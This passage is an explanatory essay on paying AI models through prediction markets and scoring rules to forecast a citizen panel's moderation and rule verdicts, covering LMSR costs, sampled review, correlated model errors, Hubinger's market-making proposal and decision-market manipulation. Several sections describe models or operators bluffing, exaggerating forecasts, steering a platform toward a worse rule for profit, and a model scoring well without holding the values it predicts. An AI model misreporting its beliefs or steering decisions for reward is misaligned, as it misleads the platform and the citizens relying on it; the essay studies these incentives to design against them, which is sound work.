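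The platform would rarely pay that much, because it loses the maximum only if traders push the price of the actual outcome to $1. On a post that 60 percent of the public would restore, well-informed traders stop pushing the price up at 73 cents, and the market costs the platform about $11 on average. The platform can lower its expected cost further by opening the market at its own best estimate, as Hanson advises. If past panels restored 80 percent of posts, opening at 80 cents lowers its maximum expected cost from $69 to $50 a question. However, the platform could then lose as much as $161 on a single question if traders correctly predict that the panel will not restore the post.

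Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest public prediction markets, have no such subsidy built into their pricing. They match buyers with sellers, so a trader needs somebody to take the other side. An LMSR market works even when only one model trades. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that the market is then just a scoring rule for a single forecaster.

### Paying when the panel judges only a sample

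The platform has 1,000 cases, but the panel will rule on only 50. Forecasters of scientific replication face much the same problem. Wang and Yu describe SCORE, a programme that asked hundreds of researchers whether 3,000 studies would replicate, although only a small fraction of the studies will be tested.

If the platform cancels all trades on the unreviewed cases, a model's expected payment per case is a twentieth of what it would be under full review. Honest reporting still has the highest expected payoff, because dividing every payoff by 20 doesn't change their ranking. But the reward for research also shrinks. Reading the file on the parasite post was worth 9 cents to X under the quadratic rule, and is now worth less than half a cent.

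The platform can restore the incentive by dividing payments on reviewed cases by the sampling rate, which here multiplies them by 20. By X's own estimate, moving the price from 50 to 80 cents in the LMSR market earns $19.27 on average, whether the panel reviews every case or the platform pays 20 times as much on a reviewed 5 percent. The maximum bill also stays at about $69,000, because the platform pays at most 20 times $69.31 on each of 50 cases.

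The scaling makes trading riskier. If the panel reviews the parasite post, X now wins $940 or loses $1,833. Over 1,000 unrelated cases like this, X expects to make about $19,300 with or without the scaling, but the standard deviation of its profit rises from about $1,750 to $7,800. A trader who dislikes risk will buy less, so the price will stay below its estimate. One remedy is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.84 gives an 84 percent chance of winning. Even a cautious forecaster wants the best chance of winning, so caution no longer distorts its report.

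The platform can give cases different chances of review. If it wants the panel to see more of the hard cases, it can give those a 20 percent chance and pay 5 times the score, and give the rest a 2 percent chance and pay 50 times the score. But every case needs some chance of review. If only the most heavily traded cases went to the panel, one of the options in Vitalik Buterin's 2024 essay, no multiplier could give models an incentive to predict accurately on the others.

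The sample must stay hidden until predictions are in. A model that knew the 50 cases in advance could research only those and guess the other 950, or slant its answers to the 950 in its operator's favour without losing any payment. Partial knowledge is also harmful. If a model can tell that some type of case has a 1 percent chance of review instead of 5, the twentyfold payment gives it only a fifth of the intended incentive on those cases. The safest procedure is to draw the sample after the market closes, so that no list can leak while models are still predicting.

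If the organiser refunds bets on unreviewed cases, traders have reason to consider only what the panel would say if it reviewed the case. Another of Buterin's options is to settle those bets on whichever answer the average price is closer to. If the panel reviews one case in 10,000, a trader's profit under this rule depends almost entirely on where other traders push the price. A model that put the chance of the panel restoring a post at nearly 100% would still sell if it predicted that the average price would finish below 50 cents.

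A single juror costs less than a panel, and a payment rule can partly correct for the noise in one juror's verdicts. In the earlier calculation from Deep Funding's data, one juror agreed with the majority of possible jurors 72 percent of the time. Wang and Yu present a "surrogate" scoring rule for such cases. When the juror says yes, the platform pays the model 1.64 times its score for a yes minus 0.64 times its score for a no, and the multipliers are swapped when the juror says no. On average, the model then earns what it would have earned if scored against the majority view. If the majority would restore the post, for example, X either receives $1.34 or loses 2 cents, and averages 96 cents. The platform has to know the error rate, and the rule doesn't correct a bias that most jurors share.

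### Buterin's weighted combination

In Buterin's February 2025 contest among AI models, entrants submit lists of answers, such as credit weights for software projects. The organiser pays them according to how much their lists contribute to the best mixture of lists, without using prices.

The organiser scores lists against the jurors' comparisons. If a juror says project B is worth five times as much as project A and a list implies three times, the penalty is (ln 3 − ln 5)², or about 0.26. Because the score uses logarithms, overestimating a ratio by a factor of five has the same penalty as underestimating it by that factor. The organiser then looks for the mixture of lists with the smallest total penalty. The mixing weights can't be negative and must sum to one, and they determine each entrant's share of the reward.

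In Buterin's example with two lists, P and Q, the best weights are 0.199 and 0.801. Suppose the organiser mixes the logarithms of the lists. If their errors are unrelated, these weights mean that P's average squared error is about four times Q's. P still gets a fifth of the money because it is right in some places where Q is wrong. If P had repeated all of Q's mistakes and added unrelated ones, it would get nothing. The scheme therefore rewards an unusual model more than a ranking by accuracy would.

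Suppose somebody submits a second copy of Q. Any two weights that add up to 0.801 produce the same mixture, so the formula doesn't determine how to divide the reward between the copies. The organiser might give each 0.4005. Q's author would then gain nothing by entering the same list under two names, which is an advantage over rewarding each good entry separately. But if a rival submitted the copy, Q's author would lose half the reward.

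A near-copy is worse, because it can take all the weight from the original. Suppose P's author could see Q, and replaced P with a list made of 99 percent Q and 1 percent P. The new list is slightly better than Q, because the best mixture contains some of P. Adding more Q would move it further from that mixture, so the formula gives the near-copy a weight of 1 and Q a weight of zero. Under a market scoring rule, the same entrant would earn only the small improvement in score over Q. A weighted combination therefore needs sealed entries, whereas a market can publish its price throughout.

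### When honest reports stop paying

A market scoring rule guarantees that honesty is best only for a trader who trades once. A trader who can trade again may do better by bluffing. Suppose X estimates 80 percent but first pushes the price from 50 cents down to 30. If Y takes this as bad news and sells down to 20, X can return and buy up to 80. By its own estimate, X then expects to make about $49, compared with $19 from an honest trade. If nobody trades in between, the bluff costs X nothing. But Y may not be fooled. If Y buys up to 70 before X returns to buy up to 80, and the panel restores the post, X loses about $38 instead of making the $47 an honest trade would have earned.

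Whether bluffing is profitable depends on how the traders' information is related. Chen and Pennock survey work on LMSR markets in which traders move in a fixed order. Suppose that X and Y have each polled a few different citizens, so that once the verdict is known, one poll carries no further information about the other. The only equilibrium is for both to reveal what they know at the first opportunity. But suppose the verdict depends on two unrelated facts, such as whether the author apologised and whether the insult referred to the mayor's official conduct, and each model knows only one of them. Revealing what they know immediately is then not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades. One proposed fix is to shrink b over time, so that holding back costs traders more.

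Laboratory experiments by Jain and Sami, which Chen and Pennock also review, partly support this. With a fixed trading order, people manipulated more when they held facts unrelated to one another's. When people chose when to trade, that difference disappeared and the market did worse at combining what they knew. An organiser could give each model one turn in a set order, but an operator with two models would still get two turns.

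Prizes distort reports in a different way. Suppose two models compete for a single prize under the quadratic rule. One estimates that an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the other reports 90 percent. If the first model reports its honest estimate, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it has a 20 percent chance of winning. Reporting 95 percent raises that chance to 80 percent, because it then wins if the event happens. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games, described a similar strategy. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

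The platform's plan has this problem because it intended to rely on whichever model best predicted the 50 rulings for the other 950 cases. If being chosen is worth more than the scoring payments, the models are in a winner-take-all contest even though each payment follows a proper rule. The resulting exaggeration harms an organiser who wants to adopt a single winner's probabilities. It can help an organiser who averages the forecasts, since Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones.

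Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With n contestants, each one's chance is one plus its score minus the others' average score, all divided by n. On the parasite post, X would have a 44 percent chance of the prize, Y 35 percent and Z 21 percent. When there are many questions, they propose holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If X had the same odds in all 50 reviewed cases, it would win the prize a little over 70 percent of the time, and its chance would approach certainty as the number of cases grew.

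This repeated version guarantees honesty only if learning one verdict wouldn't change a model's forecast of another. Using a fresh panel for every case might come close to meeting this condition, but a single standing panel would not, because its first few rulings would reveal whether it leans towards free expression or civility.

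## AI models as traders

The results on scoring rules describe a forecaster that tries to maximise its expected payment. A language model doesn't keep the money it wins and may not be trying to win any. Whether the results apply to it depends on what a good score leads to, which could be money for the model's operator, more weight in the final answer, selection over other models, or a change to the model through training.

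### What a good score leads to

If the money goes to the operator, the results apply to the operator, who decides which model to enter and whether to adjust its answers. Suppose Z is overconfident, and the panel restores only 75 percent of the posts that Z gives a 90 percent chance of being restored. Under the quadratic rule, submitting 90 percent for these posts costs the operator an average of about 2 cents per post, so the operator gains by changing the forecasts to 75 percent first. Even if Z doesn't respond to money, the platform then gets well-calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 75 percent chance happen 75 percent of the time. The argument fails if the operator also cares about something other than the money, such as keeping certain posts online.

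When the reward is instead weight in the final answer, a common method is to multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to the actual verdict, then rescale the weights to add up to one. Suppose X has a small weight and estimates an 80 percent probability that the panel will restore a post, while the other models' combined estimate is 65 percent. By X's estimate, reporting 80 percent increases its weight by about 10 percent on average. Reporting 100 percent increases it by 23 percent on average, but leaves X with no weight if the panel upholds the deletion. Honest reporting maximises the expected logarithm of a model's weight, not the expected weight. An operator who wants influence over hundreds of future rounds therefore has good reason to be honest, while one who cares about a single decision may do better by exaggerating.

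Contests for selection also encourage exaggeration, as the winner-take-all examples showed, but only among entrants who act strategically. A platform that runs three fixed models and keeps the one with the best score still needs a proper scoring rule, even though none of the models responds to incentives. Otherwise, a version of X that always rounded up to 100 percent could beat the original. Under a proper rule, the model with the more accurate probabilities has the higher expected score, whether or not it responds to incentives.

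In training, a developer uses the score to adjust the model's parameters so that outputs like those that scored well become more likely. The logarithmic rule, with its sign reversed, is already the standard loss that developers minimise when they train a language model to predict the next word. Training on a proper score pushes a model's outputs towards the right probabilities on the training cases, whether or not the model develops anything like a desire for reward, but it guarantees nothing about other kinds of cases. There is also a problem if jurors see the predictions before voting, as they do in Allan Niemerg's app Verdict, because training then favours predictions that jurors are likely to adopt.

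### How well models predict what people think

The best recent evidence comes from opinion polls. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. They count a model as worth r respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a poll of r random members of the population. On 961 questions from older surveys, the models were worth 6 to 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 the best. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, they were worth 7 to 49. When the public is split 60-40, a poll of 49 people typically misses by 7 points and a poll of 23 by 10.

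By this measure, the best models estimate public opinion better than the nine citizens who would grade them. But the errors of a fresh panel are random and cancel out over many cases, whereas a model tends to repeat its error on every similar case. A tenth of the questions also accounted for half of the best model's total squared error. And panelists have to read a case file, while a poll question is usually a sentence or two about a familiar subject.

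The models did much better when they were given real answers from the same poll. On a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents with no other information, 39 when its prompt included the results of three other questions from the poll, and 51 when it included half the poll. Results from other pollsters' surveys that week barely helped. A platform could probably improve its traders the same way, by publishing some of a panel's rulings before asking for predictions on the rest. That would help X, but it would also give Y more rulings to search for habits like the leniency towards apologies.

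On moral questions, models tend to lean the same way as people, but too strongly. *Moral Machine* was a large study that asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do in various fatal dilemmas. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models closely match the average human preferences in that study, but express them almost without exception, while people are more divided. Models exaggerate in a similar way when they simulate experiments. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), Ye, Huo and colleagues had models play the participants in social science experiments and compared the effects with those in real people. The frontier models' estimates were off by 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations on average. Chiron, which the team trained to reproduce the spread of human answers, was off by 0.2.

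A majority verdict makes this kind of exaggeration worse. When public support is 60 percent, the right price is 73 cents, but a model that estimates support at 75 percent would price the contract at 95 cents. A trader who knows about the exaggeration can profit by selling, and an operator can correct for it, but both need enough past verdicts to measure it.

A platform is most likely to use a panel for contested questions, and ordinary training seems to make models worse at predicting how people answer these. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, including moral dilemmas and economic choices. The best model, now several generations old, closed about 41 percent of the gap between an even guess across all options and the real distribution of answers. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, improved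 predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided.

There is less evidence on taste. Zhu and colleagues' small model correctly predicted only 61 percent of designers' picture choices. For comparison, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the best AI systems as approaching skilled human forecasters on questions about world events.

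The models are also less accurate for some groups than for others. Bang and colleagues' best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents on surveys covering Africa, Latin America and a wider set of countries. Hu and colleagues found models weakest at simulating religious and ideological groups. Pew Research Center, summarising research that includes its own, reports that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. A market penalises these errors only in proportion to how often they lead a model to bet on the wrong verdict. A model that misjudges a group holding one panel seat in ten will rarely lose a bet on the majority verdict because of that error.

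### Simulating particular jurors

A panel of nine is closer to nine individuals than to a population, and models are much worse at predicting individuals. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models a person's demographic details and asked how that person had answered a survey question. On American social attitudes, the best model was right 59 percent of the time, the same as a table of the most common answers among similar people. On values in 63 countries, the models were right 17 to 28 percent of the time and the table about 39 percent. Applying proper scoring rules to the models' full probabilities, instead of scoring only their top answers, didn't change the result.

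The models also greatly overestimated how well identity predicts people's opinions. A person's politics explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' simulated answers. These were older models, and Bang and colleagues found that a newer one estimated groups' opinions very well when it knew the overall result. Its estimate was then as useful as asking 163 members of the group. Still, if a platform tells AI traders the political make-up of its panel, they may overreact to it and distort prices.

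In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg recounts that while building Verdict he had a model imitate the ten most active jurors in the Deep Funding round, hoping to use the results as suggestions for other jurors. He found the results "lackluster". Projects were listed alphabetically, and the simulated jurors tended to choose the first option. They also defaulted to round multipliers, such as five, regardless of the gap between the projects. He replaced the simulation with the weight-based suggestions that Verdict now shows.

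The preference for the first option is plainly a defect, which an operator can reduce by asking each question twice, reversing the options the second time. The round multipliers are harder to judge. They were wrong when Niemerg compared them with the projects' underlying weights, but the median multiplier from the pilot's human jurors was also five, so a model that outputs five may be imitating a juror quite well. If the contract's payout depends on jurors' answers, an operator who stops the model from giving round multipliers could lose money. A trader would need to know how often the simulated jurors agreed with the real ones, which Niemerg doesn't report.

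Suitable training can make models better at predicting individuals' answers and choices. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and choices from many people, then had it predict answers it hadn't seen. Across 29 domains it was right 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 to 42 percent for frontier models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on Brazilians' policy choices correctly predicted, 65 to 77 percent of the time, which of two proposals a person would prefer, even when both came from the same presidential candidate's programme and so party loyalty couldn't help.

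### Why ten models are not ten opinions

Averaging many forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If n forecasts each have error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

Var = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With ten independent models, ρ is zero and the variance falls to a tenth of σ². With a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.82σ², so the typical error shrinks by about 9 percent, compared with 68 percent for independent models. Ten such correlated models reduce the variance about as much as 1.2 independent ones would, and adding more could never match the reduction from 1.25 independent models.

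| Number of models | Independent equivalents if ρ = 0.2 | Independent equivalents if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.25 |

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas the typical correlation between people is 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common, because part of every error comes from the unpredictability of the event. For example, two forecasters who correctly give 50 percent before each toss of a fair coin have errors with a correlation of 1.

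Bang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing predictions with the share of people who gave each answer. They still found correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 between the errors of GPT and Claude models of similar strength. The best combination of the sixteen models was as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have been as informative as 207. Adding a second model typically improved on the stronger of the two by 2.7 percent, while asking the same model twice gained 1 to 3 percent. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 percent of the time.

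Models that label or judge text show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 91 percent of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models recovered the spread of human labels on similar tasks about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. Better models may not solve this, because Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that the more accurate of over 350 models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

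Traders who overlook the correlation between their judgments will push prices too far. Suppose traders X and Y each start at 50 percent and move to 80 percent after reading the same commentary on how citizens view insults to politicians. If each treats the other's trade as independent evidence, they will push the price to 94 cents. If they realise they have read the same commentary, they will stop at 80 cents. A platform can make the same mistake by counting agreement among ten models as ten independent confirmations.

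A market scoring rule rewards useful variety because it pays nothing for repeating the price and a lot for correcting a shared error. Some evidence suggests that such variety is available. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, the best way to allocate five forecasts on a question was to divide them among four models, one of them specially trained, even though the strongest general models made closely correlated predictions. Li and colleagues improved panels of five and seven models by replacing one or two of the most accurate with weaker ones that made different errors. But Bang and colleagues calculated that a new model as strong as their best would add even 20 percent only if its error correlation with the best were below 0.67, and none of the comparable GPT and Claude pairs had a correlation that low.

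### Predicting values and holding them

A model that weighs the merits of a post and a model that has studied the panel earn the same for the same predictions. A model's earnings therefore can't show whether it holds good values or has merely learned what the panel approves of.

Arguably, a model doesn't need good values of its own. The platform uses only the number a model gives for each case, so if two models always give the same numbers, their users get the same decisions. A model with admirable values might even be worse, since it could substitute its own judgment for that of the citizens the platform promised to follow. It is also unclear how the platform would choose a model for its values without a panel. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same verdict on only 63 to 77 percent of moral scenarios, and that rewording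 a scenario could change a model's verdict. Somebody has to decide which model is right when they disagree, and having models predict a panel's judgment at least leaves that decision to people.

The argument depends on the words "always give the same numbers", but the models are tested on only 50 cases. Suppose five of the platform's 1,000 cases are of a rare type, such as a post in which a child names an abuser. There is a 77 percent chance that the panel's 50 cases include none of the five. Two models that differ only on such cases would then have identical scores, and the platform would have no basis for choosing between them.

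Models often seem to reach the same moral verdicts as people, but for different reasons. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected judgments and reasons from people and models on 500 moral scenarios. The models often agreed with the human majority but differed in how much they appealed to harm, respect, promises, justice and desert. If a model gives less weight to promises than people do, the difference won't show until a case depends on a promise. Asking the model for its reasons is only a partial check, since those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), thirteen models gave loftier moral justifications than most people do, and some of them then chose actions that didn't fit those justifications.

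A good predictor also copies the panel's mistakes, such as leniency when a file opens with an apology, into the 950 unreviewed decisions. Prediction is therefore enough when the unreviewed cases resemble the reviewed ones, the panel's verdict has authority, and the model only supplies numbers. It isn't enough if the platform rewards the winning model with a new job, such as drafting the next set of rules, because the scores are evidence that the model knows what citizens approve of, but not that it would act on that knowledge when nobody is scoring it.

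### Predicting the verdict after the arguments

One response is to change what the model has to predict. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed training a model to predict what a person will think after hearing every relevant argument. This model, the market maker, states the probability that the person will answer yes to a question. A second model, the arguer, then produces whatever text will move that probability furthest. The market maker updates its estimate, and the two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops moving. The person then reads the arguments and answers. The developer scores each of the market maker's estimates against that answer, and each argument by how far it moved the next estimate. After training, the developer keeps only the market maker.

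The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If a contract costs 50 cents and the trader knows an argument that would raise the true chance to 80 percent, she can buy, make the argument and expect a profit of 30 cents. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody has such an argument left. In the parasite post example, the arguer would point out that the apology tells the citizens little and was just the first thing in the file. If they would discount the apology once they heard this, the market maker has to predict the verdict they would reach after discounting it, and Y's trick no longer works. The design therefore removes only the biases that people would give up on reflection.

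Both models have to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its score on the current step. An arguer that planned ahead could first argue the estimate down from 50 percent to 30 and then up to 80, collecting credit for 70 points of movement instead of 30. Traders in ordinary markets can profit from similar bluffs. A market maker that planned ahead might choose self-fulfilling predictions. Hubinger hopes that developers can detect planning across steps with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, and thinks this would be easier than detecting how far ahead a model plans.

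He also concedes that a person may find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and the market maker would then learn to predict a deceived person. One commenter on the proposal adds that the arguer looks for the most persuasive arguments in a given direction, not the most relevant. Letting the arguer expose earlier lies helps only if the person finds the exposure more convincing than the lie. If there is always one more argument that would change the person's mind, the estimate never settles.

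*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) called for trials of market making. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a simplified version in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025). One model played both roles for up to ten rounds, and the team checked whether its final answer was more accurate than its first. On everyday ethical dilemmas, accuracy rose by an average of about 6 percentage points for the Qwen model family and about 1 point for the GPT and Llama families. On questions about justice, it rose by 10 points for Qwen and fell by about 1 for the other two. The team also reports accuracy up to 8 percent higher than with debate, in which AI models argue opposing sides before a judge.

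No person took part, so the experiment tests whether a model improves its answers by arguing with itself, not whether it can predict what someone would conclude after hearing the arguments. Some of the gain over the first answers may also come from extra rounds of thinking. A more direct test of prediction would give some jurors only the case file and others the file plus the best arguments on each side, and score the models against both groups.

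## When the price makes the decision: incentive results

A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports as long as a trader's report can't change which reports the organiser will score. The platform's thousand moderation cases meet this condition because the platform draws the panel's sample at random. The choice between rule A and rule B violates this condition because the platform adopts the rule with the higher price and voids the contract on the other. A trader who can move the prices can therefore choose which of its own trades will count.

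### Profiting from the worse rule

Suppose the contract on rule A trades at 60 cents and the one on rule B at 80 cents. Both markets use the LMSR with b set to $100. Model X trades last, and its operator cares only about X's earnings. X estimates a 70 percent chance that the panel would accept A and an 80 percent chance that it would accept B.

If X is honest, it raises A's price to 70 cents and leaves B's alone. The platform adopts B and refunds the trades in A, so X earns nothing for correcting the only price that was wrong. But X can also push B's price down to 69 cents. The platform then adopts A and refunds the trades in B, including the ones X made against its own belief. X's trade in A stands, and its expected profit is

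b[0.7 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.40)] ≈ 0.022b

or $2.16. To earn that, X has moved the platform from a rule with an 80 percent chance of acceptance to one with a 70 percent chance.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010, eleven years after Hanson first proposed decision markets. They proved that no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every trader in a market where the option with the highest price is always chosen. The prices in the example come from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, in which a manager chooses between two software developers.

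A trader's profit depends on how wrong a price was, not on how good the adopted option is. A trader can therefore profit from getting a bad option adopted if the market overrates it. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of turning a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and she gets paid for having warned that solar would probably fail.

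A single forecaster, with no earlier price to correct, has a different reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecast scores −0.69 on average if the decision maker takes the first option and −0.56 if she takes the second, because a likely failure is easier to predict than a coin toss. The forecaster therefore does better by understating the first option's chances so that she takes the second. A platform that paid a model this way would reward it for favoring rules that panels reliably reject over rules that divide them.

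### Leaving part of the choice to chance

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker give every option some chance of adoption, whatever the final prices, and divide the payments on the adopted option by the chance it had. If A has a 5 percent chance, the platform multiplies payments on A by 20, as it did when its panel reviewed only 5 percent of cases. X then expects to earn the same from its trade in A however likely the platform is to adopt A, so it gains nothing by changing those odds.

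X can no longer lie about B for free. Pushing B's price from 80 cents to 69 now costs X about 0.031b on average, more than the 0.022b it expects to gain from A. The table shows X's expected profit with b at $100.

| What X does | Highest price always wins | Random choice, scaled payments |
|---|---|---|
| Raises A to 70 cents, leaves B at 80 | $0 | +$2.16 |
| Raises A to 70 cents, pushes B to 69 | +$2.16 | −$0.91 |

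Here the random draw decides which rule applies to everyone, whereas in the moderation cases it only decided which posts the panel would review.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the randomness is necessary if every honest forecast is to earn strictly more than every dishonest one. If the platform is certain not to adopt B, it will never see a verdict on B, so no payment can depend on whether X told the truth about B. As with any market scoring rule, the guarantee covers traders who trade once and don't mind risk.

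This honesty requires the platform to sometimes adopt the rule it thinks is worse. In the example, the average loss is small, since giving A a 5 percent chance lowers the overall probability of acceptance from 80 to 79.5 percent. But a disastrous rule would also get a 5 percent chance, so before trading starts the platform has to exclude any rule that would be unacceptable to adopt. It also has to go through with the draw, and traders have to believe that it will. Chen and colleagues concede that knowingly risking the choice of the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager.

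The other drawback is the size of the payments. Suppose both markets opened at 50 cents, A closed at 70 and B at 80, and the platform can't afford to lose more than $1,000. It must give A at least a 3.4 percent chance of being chosen. If it could lose $10,000, it could lower that chance to 0.34 percent. The expected payment is the same either way, but the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance shrinks.

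Ordinary traders would rather buy and sell shares than submit probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to get the same incentives from tradable shares. Traders pay the usual LMSR price and get no refund. A share in A pays nothing if the platform adopts B, but it pays one dollar divided by A's chance of adoption if the platform adopts A and the panel accepts it. Expected profits match those of the scoring-rule version, while actual profits differ a lot. For X's honest trade in A, with a 5 percent chance of adoption, they look like this:

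| What happens | Chance | Scoring-rule version | Tradable shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform adopts B | 95% | $0 | −$29 |
| It adopts A and the panel accepts it | 3.5% | +$308 | +$855 |
| It adopts A and the panel rejects it | 1.5% | −$575 | −$29 |
| Average | | +$2.16 | +$2.16 |

With shares, X can lose only the $29 it paid at the start, so the platform never has to collect a debt of $575 from the operator of an AI model. The platform takes on the risk instead, and could lose more than $855. Anyone can buy a yes share and a no share in A together for a dollar. Buying the pair doesn't move the price, but the pair pays $20 if the platform adopts A. Somebody who bought 10,000 pairs would have a 5 percent chance of collecting $200,000. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, suggests that the organiser spend the money it takes in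 on insurance. For X's trade, the platform would pass the $29 to an insurer, which would pay out $575 if the platform adopted A. If the platform found an insurer willing to take that bet, it would owe no more than in the scoring-rule version.

### Asking for a recommendation

A platform that won't choose policies at random can ask for less information. It could have one model name the rule it thinks best, always follow that advice, and give the model a stake in the result.

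Suppose the platform sells X up to 100 shares, each paying a dollar if the panel accepts whichever rule X recommends. The first share costs almost nothing, and the price rises steadily to a dollar for the hundredth. X thinks the panel would accept B with 80 percent probability and A with 70 percent. If X recommends B, it buys shares until the price reaches 80 cents. Its 80 shares cost $32 and pay $64 on average, for an expected profit of $32. If it recommends A, it buys 70 shares and expects to make $24.50. X therefore recommends B, and the platform can infer X's 80 percent estimate from the number of shares it buys.

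Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that if a payment rule makes it best for the expert to recommend honestly, it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares like this. Apart from the recommendation, such a rule can strictly reward the expert only for revealing how good they expect the result to be on average. Any bonus for getting other details right would tempt the expert to recommend an option whose details are easy to predict.

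With a verdict of "acceptable" or "not acceptable", the average is the probability of acceptance, so the platform learns all it needs about B but nothing about how close A came. The restriction matters more if shares pay according to the number of yes votes. One rule might be certain to get five yes votes out of nine, while another might be equally likely to get nine or one. Both average five, so X has no strict incentive to say which kind of rule it is recommending, even if the platform wants to know how divided people are.

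When several experts take part, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the organiser shouldn't let them bet against the adopted option. An expert who profits when that option fails has a reason to steer the organiser towards one that is likely to fail. But in an ordinary market, selling also corrects prices that are too high, so banning these bets removes part of what makes a market useful.

Paying for results also requires the platform to put a value on every result in advance. Hudson objects that people often can't do this, and that the method can fail if the result changes what the decision maker values or can report honestly. For example, suppose a rule would drive critics off the platform, and a panel drawn from the remaining users would be content with it a year later. X would earn the most by recommending that rule.

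Hudson's own solution is to score models against each other. Suppose X and Y both estimate a 70 percent chance for A and 80 percent for B. The platform adopts the rule with the highest forecast from either model and pays each model its score on that rule minus its rival's. If X got A adopted, it would gain nothing, because Y is just as accurate about A. In the ordinary market, X profited because it was competing with an old price of 60 cents, but here its competitor has the same information. The platform can therefore adopt the best option every time, without choosing at random. In toy training experiments, Hudson found that this scoring made models' predictions more accurate and could remove manipulation that they had already learned.

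Hudson proves the main theorem for forecasters who all know the true probabilities, but steering can become profitable again when one of them knows more than the others. Suppose Y gives A only 50 percent. If X reports honestly, the platform adopts B, on which the two models agree, and X earns nothing. If X reports 81 percent for A, the platform adopts A. Under the quadratic rule, X loses less for exaggerating than Y does for its larger error, so X comes out about 3 cents ahead on average. Because AI models' errors are so strongly correlated, they may be closer to the theorem's assumption than people are, with less to gain from steering.

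### Manipulation in an experiment with urns

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people trade the way these results say a calculating trader would. The experiment used two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black ones. A computer played the role of a decision maker trying to draw a black ball without knowing which urn was better. The researchers told participants exactly how many black balls each urn held. Participants traded for eight rounds in two LMSR markets, one per urn. The researchers had excluded nearly half of all applicants for failing a test on the rules. On average, manipulation would have earned five times as much as honest trading.

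In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone under one of four decision rules:

- Unconditional: the computer drew a ball from both urns, so neither market was void.
- Random: it chose an urn by a fair coin toss.
- Deterministic: it always chose the urn with the higher price.
- Probabilistic: it was more likely to choose the urn with the higher price, but might choose either.

Some people did manipulate the prices. In rounds where lying could be profitable, the two prices were a total of about 6 points further from the truth under the deterministic and probabilistic rules than under the unconditional one. In rounds where it couldn't, the rules made no significant difference. The damage to decisions was modest, since most of the mistakes happened even when nobody had a reason to lie. The worse urn ended with the higher price 21.8 percent of the time under the deterministic rule, compared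 with 17.4 percent under the unconditional rule and 18.9 percent under the random one.

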